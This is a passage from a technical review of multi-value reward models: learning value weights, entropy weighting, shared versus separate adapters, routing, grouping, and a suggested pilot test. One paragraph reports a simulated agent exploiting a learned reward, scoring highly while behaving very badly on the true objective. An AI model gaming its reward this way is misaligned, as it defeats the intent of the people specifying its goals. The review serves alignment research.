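Wrong weights become a problem when the values are not related in the usual way. If the city and highway routes were equally comfortable for the driver with true weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), the true weights would put the city route ahead by 0.20, but the learned weights would put it ahead by only 0.02. If the highway's lead on sustainability then grew from 0.8 to 1.0, the learned weights would put the highway ahead, but the driver would still choose the city route.

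The learned totals get 5% of the random pairs wrong for this driver, so the random pairs contain some of the missing information. These pairs include bad routes that no driver would take. Asking people to compare such routes could therefore reveal priorities that don't show in their everyday choices.

Weight recovery was far better in the firefighting simulation, where the largest error was 0.002 even with learned value scores. Professionalism and proximity conflict more there, so changing the weights changes the behaviour. The simulated firefighters also choose actions with probabilities that depend on the scores, while the drivers always take their best route. A firefighter's behaviour therefore shows how strongly they prefer an action as well as which action they prefer.

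### Weighting by entropy

Weights can also reflect how reliable the scores are. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give less weight to safety rules whose ratings are widely spread. They chose ten rules from a pool of 100, covering topics such as discrimination and privacy. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rated both responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. A reward model with one head per rule learned to predict these ratings, which run from 0 to 1.

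The method measures spread by entropy. If a rule gives rating *z* with probability $p_z$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

Entropy is zero when every response gets the same rating, and highest when all the possible ratings are equally common. The weight on rule *k* out of *R* rules is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{R} e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with τ set to 2. A larger τ makes the weights more equal. Suppose there are two rules and five possible ratings. The first rule uses all five equally often, so its entropy is 1.61. The second gives one rating 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so its entropy is 0.33. Their weights are 0.34 and 0.66.

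The reason for this formula is that rules with higher entropy tended to be less accurate. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one preference dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on both combined. Accuracy means how often a rule's rating was higher for the response that people preferred overall. A privacy rule could measure privacy perfectly and still have low accuracy because privacy seldom decided which response people preferred.

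Li and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench's safety tasks with two backbones. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Weights on the ten rules | Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0 | Not in the comparison |
| Entropy weights | 88.5 | 83.1 |

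The entropy weights did best with both backbones and needed no extra training. But on the first backbone, their gain over equal weights came mostly from one task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four tasks, the two weightings differed by at most 2 points. On the second backbone, equal weights did worse than random ones, so part of the 5.4-point gain there comes from an unusually weak baseline.

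The paper's theorem proves that a rule gets almost no weight in training if it doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The paper equates such rules with rules of maximum entropy, but these are different properties, so the theorem doesn't explain why entropy should work. A rule could use all its ratings equally often and still rank every pair correctly, or almost always give the same rating and be useless. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an observation about these ten rules and these datasets, and a developer should check it again for other values.

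Entropy also can't correct a difference in scale. Multiplying all of a rule's ratings by three leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the entropy and the weight stay the same while the rule's influence on the total triples. The method depends on all the ratings using the same 0-to-1 range. The weights don't measure importance either, since a serious danger that is hard to rate would get a low weight.

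### The case for learning values and weights together

ENCORE and ArmoRM finish the value scores before they set the weights. In the supplement to their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that working in this order can fail when the labels contain only rankings. Their counterexample has two values and three options, A, B and C. A person ranks the options A, C, B on the first value and B, C, A on the second, and overall prefers A to B and B to C.

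Two sets of scores fit both single-value rankings perfectly:

| Option | First set of scores | Total with weights (0.6, 0.4) | Second set of scores | Total with weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

The weights (0.6, 0.4) reproduce the overall ranking with the first set of scores, but no weights reproduce it with the second. Preferring A to B requires $w_1 > w_2$, but preferring B to C requires $w_2 > 0.3w_1 + 0.7w_2$, which simplifies to $w_2 > w_1$. A developer who learned the values first could end up with the second set and only then find that no weights work.

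The two sets differ in where C falls between A and B on the second value. This is a more serious problem than the tripled efficiency scores because rescaling the whole value can't correct it. Graded labels would prevent it, because they would put the preference for B over C on the second value at 0.67 under the first set and 0.57 under the second. That is why the same group can learn the values first in the paper with the two routes, where the labels are graded, and argue against that order here.

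Learning everything together creates the opposite risk, because overall choices can distort a value to make the choices easier to predict. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore put grounding coherence first. Among the scoring functions that agree best with the value labels, they look for those that also explain the overall choices. In practice, training minimizes a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{choices}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

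where $L_i$ is the loss on labels for value *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is a multiplier that sets its priority. (The paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which would reward a poor fit to the value labels.) Each multiplier starts at 0.01. It rises whenever coherence on that value is below the best level reached so far, and shrinks slightly when coherence is back at that level. Without the shrinking, the value labels could keep gaining priority after the model already ranked all of them correctly.

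### Train choices in Switzerland

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this method on real choices by 388 people in Switzerland. Each person chose between two train routes nine times, for 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The model had separate networks for time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, and each network received all four features.

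The passengers made overall choices but never compared routes on a single value, so the researchers used simple rules to label those comparisons. They labelled the faster route more time-efficient, the cheaper route more cost-efficient, and a route with both a shorter headway and fewer changes more comfortable. In 28% of cases, one route had the shorter headway and the other had fewer changes, so the rule gave no comfort label and the model could score comfort freely.

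With one set of weights for everyone, coherence was 1.000 on all three values, and the model reproduced 80.7% of each person's choices on average. But the learned weights on time, cost and comfort were (0, 0, 0.99), as if people chose on comfort alone. The researchers suggest that the model used the open cases (28%), where the comfort network could give the cheaper or faster route a higher comfort score without contradicting any label.

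The weight of 0.99 is also hard to interpret as importance. The value labels only rank one route above another, and the networks' outputs have no lower limit, so the three sets of scores may have very different scales. A small weight on time could still matter if the time scores varied enough.

The researchers compared several methods of training the same kind of network. The table gives the percentage of choices and value labels that each method reproduced.

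| Training | Overall choices | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choices only | 96.4 | About 50 or less | About 50 or less | About 50 or less |
| Together, with multipliers fixed at 0.01 | 89.5 | 64.2 | 89.9 | 94.9 |
| Together, with coherence first | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Values first, then weights | 75.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the rising multipliers, the model predicted more choices correctly, but its time score reproduced only 64.2% of the time labels. Separate networks didn't prevent this, because training on the overall choices still changed all three. The constraint restored full coherence but lowered accuracy on overall choices by nearly nine points.

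Learning the values first did worst on overall choices, even though the researchers gave each of its two stages 20,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the combined method. They take this as practical support for learning values and weights together. The 5.7-point gain shows that overall choices helped select among scores that fit the labels equally well, but not that the new scores measure the values better. The comfort score may have gained its predictive power by picking up differences in time and cost.

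Using three sets of weights instead of one raised the share of choices reproduced to 84.5%. About 262 people were in a group with a weight of 0.92 on comfort. Another 88 were in a group with a weight of 0.70 on time, and the remaining 38 were in a group with a weight of 0.89 on cost. Business trips made up 23% of the time-focused group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips made up 16% of the cost-focused group, compared with 8%. Trip purpose was not an input to the model, so the groups seem to reflect real differences in priorities. Comparing groups is safer than interpreting one group's weights, because all the groups use the same three scores and any error in scale affects them equally.

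### Firefighters and a simulated car

In their 2026 follow-up, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions. They compared three algorithms that learn value scores from simulated people:

- SVSL learns from a fixed set of comparisons, with coherence first.
- SVSL-P starts the same way, then keeps collecting comparisons as it learns how to act. It asks randomly chosen people about pairs of new trajectories, both on each value and overall.
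- PbMORL also collects new comparisons during training, but it can ask for a preference under any mixture of weights. It has no rule that puts coherence first.

The firefighting test used 15 simulated people and a smaller version of the earlier simulation, with 400 states and 5 actions. The car test used 28 people and a car that tries to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). Each person compared 200 pairs of trajectories on each value and 200 by overall preference, and the researchers kept half of these comparisons for testing. The table gives the share of test comparisons reproduced, averaged over ten random seeds.

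| Test | Comparisons | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Firefighting | Proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Firefighting | Overall | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Car | Achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Car | Safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Car | Comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Car | Overall | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |

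All three algorithms used one network per value with the same architecture, so parameter sharing can't explain the gaps. SVSL and SVSL-P both prioritize coherence, which suggests that the extra comparisons account for most of the difference between them. PbMORL and SVSL-P differ in both their training objective and their queries, so the results don't show which matters more. These two algorithms were almost equal on achievement in the car test.

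The researchers then trained a simulated agent on the learned scores and measured how far its true weighted total fell below that of the best known behaviour, taking the worst shortfall across different weights. In the firefighting test, the shortfall was 45.1 for SVSL, 0.67 for PbMORL and 0.12 for SVSL-P. SVSL's agent behaved very badly even though SVSL had reproduced 91.5% of overall preferences in that test. An agent looks for whatever behaviour earns the highest learned score, including behaviour that none of the fixed comparisons covered.

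In the car test, the shortfalls were 14.8 for SVSL, 1.10 for PbMORL and 1.15 for SVSL-P. The gap between the last two is well within the variation between seeds, so SVSL-P's lead of 13 points on safety and 10 on comfort made no clear difference to how well the car drove.

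## Which design suits which situation?

Separate models make most sense when every value has plenty of labels, the values have little in common, and the developer expects to revise one value without retesting the others. A shared model makes most sense when labels are scarce, the values depend on similar features, and scoring must take little compute. Real projects usually meet some conditions from each list, and several designs fall between the two.

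### Labels, overlap and revisions

A value with few labels gains more from sharing features than a value with many. Suppose safety has 50,000 comparisons and comfort has 500. Safety can probably support its own model, while comfort may need features learned from other labels. To share in one direction only, the developer can train the safety model, freeze a copy of its backbone, and fit a comfort head on top. The comfort labels then can't change the safety score. This helps only if comfort depends on features that the safety training produced or preserved.

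Overlap between values is harder to judge in advance, because a halo effect can make labels correlate and two values with opposite labels can still depend on the same features. The most reliable check is to train values together and see whether accuracy on each one rises or falls. Five values form only ten pairs, so a developer who uses adapters can try them all.

Separate adapters suit a developer who expects to revise the labels for individual values. Suppose annotators misunderstood the guidelines for honesty, and the developer collects new labels. Retraining changes only the honesty score if each value has its own adapter, but it can change all five scores if the values share a trainable backbone, so the developer then has to retest all five. With either design, the developer has to check that the new honesty scores are still on the same scale as the others.

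### Auditing one value

An auditor needs a separate score for each value, which rules out a pooled model. Separate heads supply these scores but may compute them from much the same parts of the network. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, lists the ten components that contributed most on each of four dimensions, including helpfulness and safety. The reported overlaps imply that any two lists for ArmoRM, which has separate heads, shared six to eight components, compared with nine or ten for a single-score model from Skywork. ArmoRM's scores are easier to trace to different components, but most of those components still contribute to several values. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than their number of heads.

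A shared model also needs its own audit, even if the single-value models have been audited. Tanwar and Atanasova compared the important neurons in their mixed model with those in each single-value model. For helpfulness, 60% of the neurons that were important in at least one of the two models were important in both. For harmlessness, the figure was 50%.

### What five values cost to run

An 8-billion-parameter backbone at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 GB. Five full copies take up 80 GB.

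Adapters are far smaller. The rank-16 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has 26 million trainable parameters, which take up 52 MB at two bytes each. If an adapter for the larger backbone were twice that size, five would add about 0.5 GB. Heads can be smaller still, although *IntelliAsk*'s transformer heads take up 300 MB in total.

Adapters save memory but not much computation. Each one changes the features inside the backbone, so the model has to process a response again for every value, while heads on one backbone need only one pass for all the values.

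| Design for five values | Memory for weights | Passes through the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 80 GB | 5 |
| One backbone, five adapters | About 16.5 GB | 5 |
| One backbone, three adapters for groups of values | About 16.3 GB | 3 |
| One backbone, five small heads | Little more than 16 GB | 1 |

A developer can reduce the number of passes by placing adapters only in the last quarter of the layers. The first three quarters then run once for all five values, and the last quarter runs five times. The total is 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 passes, but only the last quarter of the layers can process the text differently for each value.

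These resource demands matter most in reinforcement learning, where the reward model continually scores new responses. To score a fixed dataset, a developer can load five full models one at a time, so the weights never take up more than 16 GB of memory.

### The designs in between

Intermediate designs differ in what they keep separate, and so in how easily a developer can revise one value.

| Design | What is separate | What is shared | Can a developer revise one value alone? |
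|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter per value | Each value's adapter and head | A frozen backbone | Yes |
| Private adapters plus a shared one | Each value's private adapter and head | A frozen backbone and one trained adapter | Yes, if the shared adapter stays frozen |
| Groups of compatible values | Each group's adapter, and each value's head | A frozen backbone, and an adapter within each group | No, but only its group changes |
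| Experts chosen by a router | Each expert's parameters | A backbone, and often the experts themselves | Usually not |
| Shared training, then separate fine-tuning | Each value's final adapter and head | The starting weights | Yes |

Much of the evidence for these designs comes from policies (the systems that write answers or choose actions) rather than reward models. This evidence can show that a design works technically, but not that it makes each value's score more accurate.

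### Adapters and the problem of adding them

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses one adapter per policy on a frozen language model to save memory. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each of its six objectives a private adapter and adds a common adapter that all six share. Each training step updates only the common adapter and the private adapter of one randomly chosen objective. The six objectives are prediction tasks built from recorded behaviour, so the paper is an example of the architecture rather than evidence about human values.

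In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The adapters change how a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B gives advice. For each question, the system scores each value by multiplying its relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1) by its importance to the user. It then adds the adapters for the two highest-scoring values to the base model.

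The rank correlation between users' priorities and the values that a language model detected in the advice was 0.13 for the original chatbot, 0.38 with the adapters, and 0.37 with a prompt based on the user's priorities among the relevant values. The adapters alone thus did about as well as the prompt, which is much easier to set up. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.52 but lowered the quality of the reasoning, from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5 in GPT-4o's ratings and from 4.1 to 3.9 in human ratings.

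Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that adapters for conflicting values may partly cancel or interact in unintended ways when added together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to prevent such interference during training. They also train text models, with one set of weight changes per value. They train the first set normally, and each later set on its own value's comparisons plus a penalty for statistical dependence between its weight changes and the earlier ones. The earlier sets stay fixed, so adding a value doesn't disturb them.

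Xu and colleagues then merge the sets into one model. Merging weights usually have to add up to 1, but here each can be anything from 0 to 1, and the researchers keep the combinations with the best trade-offs on validation data. The table shows their results on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with scores from two small reward models, where higher is better.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
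|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Freer merging weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dependence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both changes | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty made the larger difference, though the paper reports no measure of variation for these scores. When Xu and colleagues applied one value's weight changes alone, the version with the penalty did about as well as the one without it, so the penalty helps mostly when weight changes are merged. A developer can avoid merging by applying each value's weight changes separately and adding the scores, which takes one pass per value.

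### Groups of compatible values

Grouping is a compromise when some values help each other and others interfere. Zhang and colleagues tested their grouping method on ten robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They first trained one policy on all ten tasks. They then used its gradients to estimate how well it would do after fine-tuning on various subsets of the tasks, without running the fine-tuning. They measured the compatibility of two tasks as the average estimate over the subsets that contained both, and used a clustering algorithm to form groups from these measurements.

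| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One ordinary policy for all ten tasks | 71.3% |
| One policy with soft modularization | 82.0% |
| Three random groups | 58.2% |
| Three groups based on gradient similarity | 69.6% |
| Three groups based on estimated performance | 94.0% |

Soft modularization sends each task through a different mix of modules in one network. Zhang and colleagues also used it within their groups, so 82.0% is a fairer baseline than 71.3%. Against that baseline, good grouping improved the result by 12 points. Random groups did worse than full sharing, so a developer who guesses how to group values could lose accuracy.

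Two groups reached 89.5% and four reached 95.1%, so most of the benefit came from the first few splits. A developer with only five values doesn't need the estimates, because training five single-value adapters and ten pairs takes 15 runs and measures the compatibility of every pair directly. Three values can still interact in ways that training on pairs doesn't show.

### Experts chosen by a router

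A router, like ArmoRM's gating network, sets how much each part of a model counts for a given input. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses one in a reward model for sequences of actions. Several experts, each with its own parameters, evaluate the same sequence, and the router combines their outputs. The experts specialize in patterns learned from the labels, so they need not correspond to named values.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, tested a similar idea on text. They froze a 3-billion-parameter reward model and trained several linear heads on top. The comparisons came from ratings on several criteria, but training pooled them without identifying the criterion. If $s_k$ is the score from head *k* and $w_k(x)$ is the router's weight for it on prompt *x*, the probability that response A beats response B is

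$$\sum_k w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_k(A)-s_k(B))}}$$

Unlike ArmoRM, this method averages the heads' probabilities instead of their scores.

In a second stage, the heads stay fixed and the router learns from 50 examples per criterion, with the criterion written into the prompt. Heads that assign a higher probability to the correct response gain weight. If two heads start with equal weights and assign that response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the simplest version of the update sets their target weights to 0.67 and 0.33.

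Routing can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on a particular value. On a test set with nine criteria, accuracy averaged 82.2% with routing, compared with 65.9% for a single head. Accuracy on clarity rose from 47.2% to 91.7%, but accuracy on storytelling fell from 83.8% to 75.3%. On HelpSteer2's five attributes, the average rose only from 76.3% to 78.3%, and accuracy on verbosity and complexity fell.

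Shen and colleagues' results are a reason to use routing when a developer has many pooled comparisons and few labels per value. Because they didn't train named heads on the same data with the criteria identified, the results don't justify discarding existing value labels. Unnamed heads are also harder to audit, and Shen and colleagues warn that some may encode harmful preferences. They suggest testing each head on safety data and switching off any that score rejected responses unusually highly.

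For policies, the most detailed test of routing is by Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*. Two of them also worked on the grouping method. Their algorithm keeps a small set of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Score each trajectory under every policy, using the current weights on the objectives.
2. Assign the trajectory to the policy with the highest score.
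3. Update each policy using only its assigned trajectories.

In the language-model tests, each policy is an adapter. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures the range and quality of the policies' trade-offs.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen3 1.7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 1B, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 1B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
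| Several policies, random assignment | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Several policies, routed | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Random assignment is the better baseline because it uses the same number of policies. Routing beat it clearly in one of the four tests and by at most 0.01 in the others. The paper gives no error bars for these results, so the small gains could be noise.

In a simpler simulation, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang found that routing helped more as two goals moved further apart. Routing did not reduce regret (the reward lost compared with the best behaviour) when the goals coincided, but it reduced regret by 5.8 at a distance of 2 and by 36.0 at a distance of 8. On Meta-World's ten tasks, the routed policies succeeded 85.6% of the time, below the 94.0% that the grouping paper reports. Both papers report 82.0% for soft modularization, but neither compares routing with grouping directly.

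### Shared training, then separate fine-tuning

This design trains reward models in two stages. The developer first trains a shared backbone or adapter on the labels for all the values, then freezes it and trains a separate adapter and head for each value on that value's labels alone. The first stage helps values with few labels, and the second lets the developer stop training at a different point for each value.

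Private adapters separate the values only partly, because every adapter starts from shared features learned from all the labels in the first stage. If the honesty labels turn out to be wrong, retraining the honesty adapter corrects the honesty score as far as the shared features allow. The old labels still affect the other scores through those features, and removing their influence completely requires repeating the first stage for all the values.

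Zhang and colleagues tried a related approach on control tasks. They trained a shared policy on one task from each compatible group, then adapted it to new tasks for 200 steps. On a pole-balancing task, the average reward after adaptation was 159, compared with 146 when the starting policy came from ordinary multi-task training. A few well-chosen tasks can provide a better start than all the tasks. The comparison doesn't include policies that skipped the shared stage, so it doesn't show how much that stage contributes.

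### A pilot test

General evidence can't settle the choice for a particular set of values, but a small experiment often can. A developer should take these steps in order:

1. Train a shared and a separate design on the same labels, starting from the same backbone.
2. Tune each design equally, with the same search budget and several random seeds.
3. Score each value on held-out pairs.
4. Test both designs on pairs in which only one value differs.
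5. Repeat the training with fewer labels.
6. Train a small policy on each reward and compare how the policies behave.

In step 3, suppose honesty has 1,000 held-out pairs, and on 100 of them (10%) exactly one of the two designs is right. If the separate model is right on 60 of these and the shared model on 40, the separate model leads by 20 pairs, or two percentage points. The earlier formula gives a standard error for the gap of about $\sqrt{0.10/1000} = 0.01$, or one point, so the lead is about two standard errors. If the designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. Across five independent tests, one per value, the chance of at least one such split would be about 25%. A two-point gap on one value out of five is therefore a reason to test that value again on new pairs, not to redesign the whole model.

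### Pairs in which only one value differs

Ordinary test pairs can't fully separate the values, because honest answers are often safe as well. *RATE* (2024) argues more generally that the average difference in a reward model's score between answers with and without an attribute measures a correlation. To find the attribute's effect, a developer has to compare two versions of the same answer, one with the attribute and one without. The effect of adding an attribute can also differ from the effect of removing it, so the test needs rewrites in both directions.

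A language model can write the second version, but someone has to check the result. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model writes upgraded and degraded answers for particular attributes, and a verification step accepts or rejects them. In one example with five attributes, all five degraded answers passed, but the upgraded answer meant to be more concise failed. For human values, people should confirm that the intended value changed and the others didn't.

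Rewriting may also change the tone or layout. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the effect of such changes by editing only surface features of a preferred response, such as formatting or length, and checking whether the reward model now scores the other response higher. A developer can use such edits as a control. If a change of tone changes the honesty score as much as a false claim does, the score isn't a reliable measure of honesty.

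A developer can compare the designs by dividing each score by its standard deviation on ordinary responses. Suppose a rewrite makes an answer honest without changing its safety. In the separate design, the honesty score rises by 1.2 standard deviations and the safety score by 0.1. In the shared design, they rise by 1.1 and 0.6. The shared design is therefore mixing the two values. If the safety score rose by 0.6 in both designs, the labels or the pretrained backbone would be the more likely cause, and separate parameters wouldn't fix the problem.

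### Fewer labels and a small policy

Repeating the training with a quarter of the labels, and again with a tenth, shows whether the ranking of the designs depends on the amount of data. A developer who plans to add values later should also reduce the number of labels for just one value, to simulate adding a new value with few labels to an established model.

The last step is necessary because held-out pairs don't cover everything a policy might try, as SVSL's agent showed when it failed in the firefighting test. The two policies in a pilot should start from the same model, train for the same number of steps, and use the same weights on scores with a common scale. People should then judge each answer on each value without knowing which policy wrote it. Neither reward model should be used to grade the results, because each policy was trained to score well on one of them.

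The table gives the design that each result favours. A "lead" means one that repeats across seeds and on new test pairs.

| Result of the pilot | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Separate models lead on most values, even against a larger shared model, and their policy behaves better | Separation |
| The shared model leads at every label count and keeps the values apart on one-value pairs | Sharing |
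| The shared model leads with few labels, but separate models catch up with more | Sharing now, or shared training followed by separate fine-tuning |
| One value loses accuracy in the shared model and the others don't | A private adapter for that value, with the rest shared |
| Some combinations of values help each other and others interfere | Groups of compatible values |
| The shared model leads on ordinary pairs but mixes values on one-value pairs | Shared training, then separate fine-tuning that includes new one-value pairs |
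| Both designs mix the same values | Better labels or another backbone before any change of design |
| The designs tie on every test | Heads on one backbone if computation is tight, or separate adapters if revisions are likely |

Even if the policies behave equally well, a developer may prefer separate training when the system also uses one score on its own, for example to enforce a minimum level of safety. Errors in that score may not show up in the behavior of a policy trained on the weighted total.
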